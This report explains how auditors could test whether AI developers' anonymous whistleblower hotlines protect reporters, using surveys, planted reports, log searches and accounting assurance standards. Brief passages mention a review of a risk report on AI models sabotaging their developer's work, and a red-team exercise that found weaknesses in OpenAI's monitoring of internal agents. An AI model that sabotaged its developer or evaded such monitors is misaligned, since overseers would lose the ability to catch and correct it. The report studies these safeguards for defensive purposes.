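The survey can't establish that the office missed most of its breaches, because several of the 15 staff members may have seen the same incident. Nine of them knew of more than one, so there were at least two incidents if their answers were accurate, but there need not have been a third. The official count of eight breaches in six years averages about 1.4 every 13 months, roughly the period the question covered, so the survey and the official count could both be right. GAO didn't check the incidents, and some may have been among the eight. The staff may also have applied a looser standard than an investigator who has to substantiate a violation.

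Even so, someone who saw only the rate of one in 12,000 wouldn't guess that one handler in six had seen an avoidable disclosure in little more than a year. The official figure includes only violations that were investigated and confirmed. Officials looked for possible violations by going through case data by hand, so they could have missed any that weren't in the files.

GAO found that the Marine Corps inspector general's office knew of no substantiated breaches, but a senior official there remembered a possible one, in which a staff member allegedly gave a whistleblower's communication to the person it accused. The office never fully investigated because the staff member had lost their job. An auditor who relied on the official count of substantiated breaches would have missed this case.

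The most common disclosure that GAO's respondents described was sending whistleblower material to the wrong official or agency. That finding is of little use for estimating how often investigators guess who filed a report, but an auditor could easily use the same method at an AI developer. The auditor could ask, "Since January, have you heard a colleague suggest who might have filed an anonymous report?" Asking people what they have witnessed is easier on them than asking them to admit to guessing themselves.

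GAO also tested the survey questions on seven employees, who read each one aloud and explained how they understood it. It then compared the people who replied with the whole group, by job and by unit, and found no meaningful differences. The figure for all 108 would still be 14% even if none of the 22 who didn't reply had seen a disclosure, and 34% if all of them had.

The survey also revealed a problem that no access review would have found. The unit that investigated complaints about the office's own staff shared its space with another unit and interviewed complainants and witnesses there. Officials replied that they used private rooms and white noise machines, and that a separate office might be worse because colleagues could see who walked in and be more certain of the reason. At an AI developer with glass meeting rooms, colleagues could likewise see who meets with investigators.

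### People who decided not to report

Some of the Defense Department's handlers didn't trust their own office to protect them. Fourteen of the 86 had considered taking a problem to its ombuds, who helps staff resolve conflicts, but decided against it at least partly because they feared exposure. Since October 2016, nine had decided not to report a colleague's misconduct at least partly for the same reason, and eight of them said the fear had influenced them "very much". When asked how well the internal process protected employees' confidentiality, 36 people said they didn't know.

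The inspector general's office complained that GAO had left out the larger number of positive answers. GAO replied that it couldn't say the other 84% or 90% had no such fear, because the figures came only from people who had considered using these routes and decided not to. An auditor who wants to know how common the fear is should ask everyone about it.

People who stay silent leave no case file, so a survey is one of the few ways to find them. But their answers can't establish whether the channel is anonymous, because staff may trust it more or less than its protections justify.

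### Randomized response

Some employees won't answer a sensitive question honestly even in a survey, because they think someone might trace the answer to them. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomized response, a method that addresses this by making each person's answer ambiguous.

Each respondent privately draws one of ten cards. Seven cards have the statement "I know, or think I know, who filed an anonymous report", and the other three have "I have no idea who filed any anonymous report". The respondent answers "yes" if the statement is true and "no" if it isn't, then puts the card back without showing it. A "yes" could therefore come from someone who suspects a colleague or from someone who suspects nobody.

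The auditor can still estimate the rate for the whole group. If *p* is the share of cards with the sensitive statement and π is the true share of people to whom it applies, the expected share of "yes" answers, λ, is

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

With seven cards out of ten, *p* is 0.7. If 38% of people answer "yes", the estimate is (0.38 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 20%.

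The cards add a lot of noise. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to stray from the truth by chance, is

√(λ(1 − λ) / n) / (2p − 1)

for *n* respondents. The next table applies this to the same example and compares it with a direct question that everyone answers honestly.

| Respondents | Standard error with the cards | Standard error with a direct question |
|---|---|---|
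| 8 | 43 points | 14 points |
| 50 | 17 points | 6 points |
| 590 | 5 points | 2 points |
| 3,000 | 2 points | 1 point |

With 50 people, an estimate of 20% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to over 50%. The method is therefore useless for a team of eight investigators, but it could work well in a survey of a large developer's whole staff.

It also protects people less than it appears to. If 20% of respondents suspect someone, the probability that a given respondent does rises from 20% to 37% once they answer "yes". Some respondents may not follow the instructions. If one in ten answers "no" regardless of the card, the expected share of "yes" answers falls from 38% to about 34%, and the estimate drops from 20% to about 10%. The cards should be physical, because survey software that chose the statement could also record which one it chose.

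### What surveys of AI company staff have found

The published surveys of AI staff are small, don't describe their samples clearly, or cover a different topic. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, includes findings from interviews and an anonymous survey of insiders. Many participants didn't know or understand their company's internal system, and some suspected a report would achieve nothing or be a trap. One person described the procedures by saying "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using an official channel, rather than dismissal. AIWI campaigns on the issue and doesn't give the number of respondents.

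At least one former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when an employee had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. If that's true, a manager who hears about a report soon afterwards already has a list of suspects. One person's account is weak evidence, but an auditor can check it in an afternoon by enrolling a volunteer in the course and looking at what the volunteer's manager receives.

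The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, the page for a podcast episode with Koch, describes AIWI's findings more starkly, reporting that most insiders at frontier labs didn't know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy. About half of the respondents weren't confident they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. They probably answered before Anthropic published its policy in December 2025, so awareness may have improved.

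Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, covers a more recent but less relevant survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm. In it, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity. The survey asked about meetings, where everyone can see who is speaking, so someone who stays silent there might still welcome an anonymous hotline.

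AIWI, an organisation that helps whistleblowers, has also designed a survey with Coventry University for staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and plans to publish a report. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer, and AIWI advises them to use a personal device. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on the survey page, but says further down that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to catch impostors. It may mean only timings and not network addresses, but the wording is ambiguous in the same way as OpenAI's promise about metadata.

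Companies don't always welcome surveys by outsiders. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, apparently over a campaign that asked the company's employees about internal whistleblower channels. The Information links such a letter to AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their policies.

An auditor hired by the company can reach the whole staff, but the company might try to work out who gave which answer. The auditor should therefore send everyone the same survey link, even though this lets someone answer twice. The auditor should also ask for as few personal details as possible and give the company no results for small groups. Even in a company of 4,000, the details "security team, London, joined this year" might describe only one person.

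### How much a denial is worth

Investigators have good reason to deny that they guess who filed a report, because guessing makes them look unprofessional and may break a rule at some companies. Many will also have forgotten their guesses, because a guess takes a second and nobody writes it down.

A denial is therefore weak evidence. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that an investigator has tried to guess who filed a report, and that an investigator who had tried would deny it 70% of the time. A denial lowers the probability only to 41%. Six denials from one team aren't independent evidence, since the team may have talked before the interviews.

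An employee's admission that they guessed who filed a report is much stronger evidence than a denial, because the employee gains nothing by admitting it. The company can encourage admissions by promising in writing not to punish anyone for telling the auditor about a guess, but the promise shouldn't protect anyone who retaliated against a reporter. A claim that someone else guessed is weaker evidence than an admission, since it may be gossip or part of a feud, but it gives the auditor something to look for.

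The best place to look is in the emails, chats and meeting notes about planted reports, never real ones. The work goes like this:

1. While the handlers still believe the planted report is real, the auditor interviews them about their general practice, without mentioning the case.
2. The auditor withdraws the report and tells them that it was planted.
3. Someone in the legal department who had no part in the case collects the messages and notes about it, using the case number and the report's distinctive phrase.
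4. The auditor reads them for suggestions about the author, such as "this sounds like" or "who would even know that?", and compares them with the interviews.
5. The auditor then talks to the managers whom the investigator contacted, and asks whether they realised that someone had filed a report and whether they discussed who it was.

If an investigator says the team never speculates about who filed a report, but the team's chat contains the names of three suspected reporters, the auditor should discount that investigator's other answers too. Finding no names in the chat is less informative, because spoken guesses leave no written record. Handlers may also speculate less than usual about a planted report, because a report about a made-up checklist gives them fewer clues than a real one.

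The handlers may well have guessed that the report came from an employee who had nothing to do with the test. When the auditor withdraws the report, everyone who heard that employee's name, including the manager who asked around, needs to learn that the guess was wrong.

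## What evidence would support an opinion that the channel is anonymous?

After tracing planted reports, searching logs, reading the vendor's documents and interviewing the handlers, an auditor still has to form an opinion on whether the channel is anonymous. The board will want that opinion, and many employees will read nothing else. Accountants have detailed rules on how much work an auditor must do before signing an opinion and how to word it, and most of those rules can be applied to a hotline.

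### Two kinds of opinion, and a report without one

Deloitte checked NordVPN's no-logs promise under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The standard lets an auditor offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make a wrong conclusion acceptably unlikely, then gives a positive opinion on whether the company's statement is correct. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests the statement is false. American accountants call the first an examination and the second a review.

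To give reasonable assurance, an auditor must check that the relevant controls are in place, because asking the people who run them isn't enough. An auditor giving limited assurance can rely more on such enquiries. For example, they could accept the IT department's statement that the firewall doesn't record visits to the hotline, when checking the firewall might have shown that it does.

Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), an auditor doing an agreed-upon procedures engagement carries out the tests agreed with the client and reports findings, which are facts that someone else could verify. The report contains no opinion, so readers draw their own conclusions. The client must confirm that the tests suit the purpose of the engagement, and the auditor must refuse the job if they clearly don't. O'Reilly's *AT-C 215 Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements*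 summarises the equivalent US standard.

Suppose a search team tries to name the authors of 20 planted reports and gets none right. The auditor could word the result in any of these ways, given enough other evidence:

| Type of report | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | The search team did not correctly name the author of any of the 20 reports. |
| Limited assurance | Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that people in the listed roles could identify a reporter. |
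| Reasonable assurance | In our opinion, people in the listed roles could not identify a reporter. |

The 20 failed attempts to identify a reporter are enough evidence for the agreed-upon procedures report. They are far from enough for reasonable assurance, because 20 failures in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also need evidence that the records a searcher would use don't exist or that the searcher can't access them.

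Limited assurance seems to suit a hotline, because an auditor who searches for ways to identify reporters and fails can say "we found no way to identify anyone." But a reader can't tell from that sentence how hard the auditor looked. The IAASB requires the auditor to state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance would have been, which may mean little to a nervous employee. A company that orders reasonable assurance also can't switch to limited assurance because the evidence fell short. If the vendor cuts off the auditor's access to its servers halfway through and no other test can supply the missing evidence, the auditor has to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or resign.

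An agreed-upon procedures report is probably the best choice for a developer's first audit, because nobody has settled yet what a hotline must do to pass. AI researchers should also be better than most readers at interpreting a result such as "0 out of 20".

### Restating "anonymous"

To give an opinion, an auditor needs criteria, the benchmarks for judging whether a claim passes. According to the IAASB, criteria should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and vague descriptions of expectations don't qualify. "The channel is anonymous" is not reliable enough, because two auditors could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. One might inspect the vendor's web form and pass the channel, while the other might let an IT administrator search the company's logs and fail it.

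The auditor therefore has to restate the claim so that it names the people who might try to identify a reporter, the means they could use and the period covered. For example:

> From April 1 to September 30, 2026, no investigator, IT administrator, executive or vendor employee, alone or with the others, could use the case file, the company's logs, the vendor's records or a request to the vendor to identify the person who filed an anonymous report.

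The auditor also needs to define "identify". They might decide that a search succeeds if it narrows the possible reporters to fewer than 50 people, or assigns a probability of more than 5% to the right one. These thresholds are arbitrary, and a company with 60 employees would need different ones, but the auditor has to set them before the tests. Otherwise, someone could argue afterwards that narrowing the possible reporters to three people doesn't count as identifying the reporter.

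Auditing the channel over a period is harder than auditing it on a single date, because the auditor needs the history of changes as well as the current settings. But reporters need the opinion to cover the day they filed.

The easiest way for a company to get a clean opinion is to leave the parts of the channel that might fail out of the criteria. If the criteria cover the vendor's web form but not the company's own network, the opinion could be accurate and still mislead people who rely on it. Under the IAASB's standard, criteria written for a particular audit are unsuitable if they would produce a report that misleads its intended users. The board also considers it desirable for the users or the client to acknowledge that such criteria suit the users' purposes. The intended users here are the staff, so the auditor should ask some of them what the draft criteria have missed, and publish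 the final criteria with the opinion.

Criteria would be easier to write for OpenAI's promise than for Anthropic's broader one. OpenAI's promise concerns only metadata, so the criteria can list the records to examine. An auditor testing Anthropic's promise would also have to set a maximum acceptable rate at which readers recognise a report's author, and few companies would want to tell staff that readers may recognise, say, up to 5% of those who submit reports.

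### Weighing the evidence

The table takes the four testable statements behind a promise of anonymity and sets out what an auditor would want for each.

| Statement | Best supporting evidence | Strongest contrary evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hotline collects no identifier | Settings, change history and raw logs from every layer, checked with planted reports | One stored network address or phone number from a planted report | A subcontractor or short-lived log that nobody listed |
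| Nobody at the company can obtain one from the vendor | The vendor has none to give, or the contract forbids it and the vendor refuses planted requests | The vendor hands over an address | Court orders; a request from someone more powerful than the tester |
| Nobody can link company logs to a report | Company logs omit hotline visits, and combined roles fail to find the author | A search team names the right volunteer and shows how | Missed logs; better tools applied to old records |
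| The text does not reveal the author | Informed readers and current language models do no better than chance | Readers name the right author and give convincing reasons | Real reporters have grievances that colleagues remember |

When the evidence supports the claim of anonymity, its strength runs roughly in this order:

1. *Design that makes identification impossible.* Nobody can search a record that doesn't exist. The auditor has to confirm this on the running system, since a network diagram shows only what someone intended.
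2. *Direct tests*, such as planted reports, test logins and searches. They show what particular people could do on particular days.
3. *Records of operation*, such as access logs and permission changes. These cover the months between tests, but only the activity that the system records.
4. *Vendor reports.* An independent accountant may have done careful work on controls that have little to do with anonymity.
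5. *Testimony*, including formal letters from management.

The order mostly follows the IAASB's rules of thumb that evidence auditors obtain directly is more reliable than answers to their questions, and that documents are more reliable than recollections. A vendor's report is not necessarily more reliable than the company's own records. The board generally prefers evidence from outside the company, but it warns that outside sources may not be knowledgeable or objective, and a vendor chooses the scope of its own report.

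Even careful testimony can be wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an example unrelated to hotlines in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions, including one about whether training had put pressure on a model's written reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that the amount of pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that it might not have been. A head of IT who says that the company keeps no record of hotline visits could also be sincere but mistaken.

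The order of evidence can reverse when the evidence counts against the claim. If an administrator admits to looking up a hotline visitor for an executive in June, and the search history confirms it, an auditor can't conclude that the channel was anonymous over any period that includes June, however well it was designed.

### A worked example

Larkfield AI, an invented developer, tells its 1,800 staff, "We cannot identify anyone who reports anonymously." The auditor declines to give an opinion on that sentence. Larkfield agrees to make the narrower statement quoted above, which covers reports by web form and telephone, and to warn staff that people who read a report may recognise who wrote it from its contents.

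The auditor finds strong evidence that the web form is anonymous. The vendor's servers store no network addresses, the change history shows no period when they did, and the support desk refuses three planted requests for a reporter's details. Larkfield's network logs leave out visits to the hotline, which the auditor confirms with test visits in May, July and September. A search team with the combined access of an investigator and an IT administrator can't identify the author of any of 20 planted reports.

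London is the exception, and the search team names the right person in four of five tests there. The office has 150 staff and a firewall that came with an acquisition. Nobody had configured the firewall to exclude the hotline from its logs, so it recorded every visit with a username.

The telephone carrier refuses to show the auditor its records, and the auditor finds no other way to check whether Larkfield could get a caller's number. About one report in ten comes by telephone.

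The auditor has to decide how widespread these problems are. Under the IAASB's standard, a problem that is material but not pervasive leads to a qualified conclusion, in which the auditor accepts the statement "except for" that problem. If the headquarters firewall had recorded visits as London's did, the statement would have been false for most staff, and the auditor should have given an adverse conclusion, that the statement is wrong. If the vendor had refused all access, the auditor would have had too little evidence for a conclusion and should have disclaimed one.

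Since the London problem affects about 8% of staff and the telephone about 10% of reports, a qualified conclusion is defensible. It might look like this:

> From April 1 to September 30, 2026, the firewall at Larkfield's London office recorded visits to the hotline, with usernames. In four of five tests, an investigator and an IT administrator working together used these records to name the person who had filed a report. The telephone carrier did not give us access to its records, so we do not know whether Larkfield could have obtained a caller's number. In our opinion, except for the effects of the London records and the possible effects of the telephone records, Larkfield's statement for this period is correct in all material respects, measured against the attached criteria. We give no opinion on whether a reader could recognise a reporter from the contents or style of a report, or on any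 date after September 30, 2026. Staff should not rely on this opinion if they report by telephone or over the London office network.

"Effects" refers to a fault the auditor found, and "possible effects" refers to something the auditor couldn't check. Many firms would resist the last sentence because it gives advice, but it may be the most useful one to an employee in London.

Larkfield also ran a recognition trial, in which readers correctly identified who wrote six of the 20 reports. The auditor describes the trial in a separate agreed-upon procedures report, without giving an opinion, because nobody had agreed on a pass mark.

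Before publishing any of this, Larkfield should stop the London firewall from recording visits and delete the old records. Otherwise, managers could learn from the audit report where to find those records. The fix won't change the conclusion for April to September, but it could support a clean one for the next period.

### What should block or end a clean opinion

A financial auditor can ignore a small error in a large set of accounts. Anonymity allows much less tolerance, because a reporter whom the company identifies has lost all of it. Any one of these findings should therefore rule out a clean opinion for the period, even if everything else passes:

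- Someone in a listed role names the author of a planted report and can show which records led there.
- A listed role can obtain an identifier, whether or not anyone has.
- The vendor hands over an identifier when asked.
- The company has a procedure for identifying reporters in an emergency, and the promise doesn't mention it.
- The company or vendor refuses access to a system that probably holds identifiers, and no other test can fill the gap.
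- Someone deletes or alters relevant logs during the audit.

The last finding means the auditor has to reconsider everything else provided by the people responsible for the missing logs. A rumour that the company knows who filed a report, or a correct but unsupported guess, is only a reason to investigate further.

An opinion covering April to September doesn't apply to October, but staff will still rely on it then. The auditor's report should therefore list the changes after which the company must stop citing the opinion. These would include a new vendor or subcontractor, decryption of web traffic, longer retention of logs, a merger of the team that reads reports with the team that searches logs, and a new compulsory question on the form. A one-year limit on citing the opinion would help guard against changes that nobody noticed.

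One such change may be coming at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 8, includes a plan to gather and centralise logs of all critical AI-development activities and have AI analyse them for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders". The company lists this among its measures for models that can automate AI research. The plan is a sensible defence against sabotage and theft, and it does not mention the hotline. But if the logs include web traffic or document views, an opinion based on the old logging arrangements would give little assurance.

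The auditor may also learn after signing that the opinion was wrong when it was issued. Suppose someone at Larkfield discovers in December that a second firewall was recording visits in June. The IAASB doesn't require auditors to keep testing after the report's date, but they must respond if they learn of a fact that might have changed the report. The engagement contract should require the company to tell the auditor about such discoveries and allow the auditor to tell the staff.

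### Can an auditor vouch for a negative claim?

Some people would object to any opinion like Larkfield's because "nobody can identify a reporter" is a claim about every possible method, including those the audit team didn't think of. Auditors could disprove the claim by identifying one reporter, but they can't prove it by trying and failing, however many times they try. A reporter's anonymity also depends on facts outside any system an auditor can inspect, such as what a colleague remembers from a meeting, and the tools for identifying reporters keep improving.

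Auditors routinely give opinions on negative claims, such as whether a statement is free from material misstatement. The IAASB doesn't expect certainty, and describes evidence as ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive". Deloitte completed a sixth engagement on NordVPN's no-logs claims at the end of 2025, which NordVPN (2026) describes as reasonable assurance. Surfshark's *ISAE 3000* (2025) is a reasonable assurance report on that VPN provider's own systems. It has a service description attached, and the procedures ran from May 14 to June 10, 2025.

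Auditors can give these opinions because their scope is narrow. NordVPN said the auditors in its 2022 engagement, which lasted less than three weeks, could report only on what they saw while they had access. Such an opinion doesn't rule out a provider changing its settings after the auditors leave.

The VPN precedent applies well to the claim that a hotline collects no identifiers, since both concern whether a company keeps certain records on a limited number of machines. It applies less well to linkage through the employer's logs. An opinion on linkage seems defensible if the logs omit hotline visits, as most of Larkfield's did. If the logs contain the visits and the opinion rests on a search team's failure to link them to reporters, the objectors are right, because the next team may succeed. An auditor should give no opinion on whether reporters can be recognized from the text of their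 reports, and should publish the trial results instead.

Even a correct opinion could do harm if it leads people to use a channel that later fails them. AIWI passes on advice from the National Whistleblower Center that insiders should generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by the legal department, because company lawyers must act in the company's interest. An employee might ignore that advice after reading that an accounting firm had approved the hotline.

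Suppose ten people a year report anonymously and the company identifies 20% of them, or two people. An audit leads to repairs that halve the risk, and its clean opinion raises the number of reporters to 30. Each reporter is then safer, but more are hurt overall because the company identifies three a year instead of two. However, 20 more concerns a year reach someone who can act on them, and at an AI developer one of those could be very important. Without an audit, staff would have no way of knowing whether to believe the company's promise of anonymity.

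The auditor can reduce the danger by putting the limits where reporters will see them. Larkfield's hotline page should carry the warnings about London and the telephone, not a badge with the audit firm's logo. The IAASB lets auditors convey a conclusion by a symbol only if the written report is readily available alongside it, but an employee in a hurry may not open the report.

### Who could do the audit

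A company's internal auditors know its systems better than outside auditors do. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as a function that reports directly to the board and is meant to have unrestricted access to internal information. It also discusses a mixed model, in which an internal chief audit executive works with outside specialists. Internal auditors could easily repeat tests after each software update. But they are also employees with colleagues and bosses, and people who use the channel may not want another group inside the company practising how to identify them.

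An accounting firm has independence rules, quality reviews and experience in wording opinions. It may lack people who can find an obscure log. If so, it can hire experts, but it stays responsible for the whole conclusion.

Security firms are better at the searching. In *DuckDuckGo VPN No-Log Policy Audit*, Szymczak and Rzepecki (2026) describe how their firm, Securitum, checked between October 2025 and January 2026 whether DuckDuckGo's VPN servers followed its no-logs policy. Practitioners who aren't accountants can use the IAASB's standard if they meet equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. A security firm that doesn't meet such rules can still publish its findings, but shouldn't present them as an assurance opinion under that standard.

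AI safety evaluators know how AI developers work and already have access to some of them. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Testing a hotline would take similar persistence. But evaluators may have little experience of keeping personnel matters confidential, and they depend on developers' goodwill for access to the next model.

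It is probably best for an accounting firm to sign the opinion, a security firm to run the searches, and internal audit to repeat the simpler tests between visits. The board's audit committee should hire the two firms, because the audit tests Compliance and Security, among other teams. Anthropic has sensible independence rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports, and it could apply them to an audit of the hotline. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in the company, and the people involved may not have financial interests or close personal relationships there. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose revenue and reputation don't depend entirely on companies like itself.

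The auditors also need to talk to staff without the company choosing whom. OpenAI's new programme for outside assessors shows how this can go wrong. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI announced on November 16 that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". One of the four, Apollo Research, said the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and isn't on a pre-approved list. A critic told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could see the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such programmes, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

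That rule may be tolerable when the audit's subject is a model. In an audit of anonymity, if an employee contacted the auditor to say they had been identified, the company would have to be told the employee's name, or at least that an employee had made contact, before the auditor could hear the details. An auditor who accepted the rule would have to treat it as a limit on the evidence and consider whether any opinion was still possible.

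The IAASB requires working papers detailed enough for an experienced outsider to understand what the auditor did and found, and the auditor may not delete anything from the completed file until the retention period ends. But it is safest to destroy lists of suspects, samples of volunteers' writing and the key to the planted reports. The auditor therefore has to decide before the work starts what will go in the file. The file can record that "device 0417" visited the hotline at 14:52 and that the search team matched it to the right volunteer, without giving any real name. If a real reporter's address turns up in a log, the auditor should record which field contained it and who could read it, but not the address. Papers without names would also do no harm if a court ordered the firm to hand them over.

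### Outside reviews so far

No AI developer appears to have published an audit of its claim that staff can report anonymously. Reviewers have either asked about the channel only briefly or examined something else.

METR came closest in its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the danger from its models undermining its work was very low. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policies applied to the report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks or the measures against them. An auditor can learn almost nothing about anonymity from this answer, because staff may have had no concerns, or may have had some and not trusted the hotline. METR similarly recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and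 documenting incidents in general if it wants to use their absence as evidence.

METR's account is more useful as a guide to access. METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's written answers, and Anthropic openly asked for volunteers on Slack. METR could contact them and other employees privately, but had interviewed only one person by the time of writing. Anthropic also checked the review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement and made no changes. METR understood that the check was for confidential information, not for approval of its conclusions. An auditor of a hotline should get the same understanding in writing.

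Anthropic has committed to internal and external reviews of its noncompliance policy, which could lead to a test of the hotline. AIWI would also like Anthropic to regularly publish figures such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the rate of retaliation. AIWI found no information in OpenAI's 2026 policy about how the company monitors its system.

Anthropic also plans to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it has followed the main procedural commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. One commitment is to maintain a process for anonymous or identified reports, with a choice of recipients. The review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the process exists and lets staff leave their names off, but never check whether anyone can still identify them.

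Proposals for wider AI audits may eventually help. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes the work of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, to promote independent audits. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI assurance levels". The lowest takes a few weeks and uses limited non-public information, while the highest involves years of continuous auditing with full access and is meant to detect deception. An anonymity audit would fit best at the second level, which takes months, includes staff interviews and is meant to reveal differences between a company's stated policies and its behaviour. AVERI doesn't carry out audits itself, so a developer would still have to find an auditor willing to sign the opinion.
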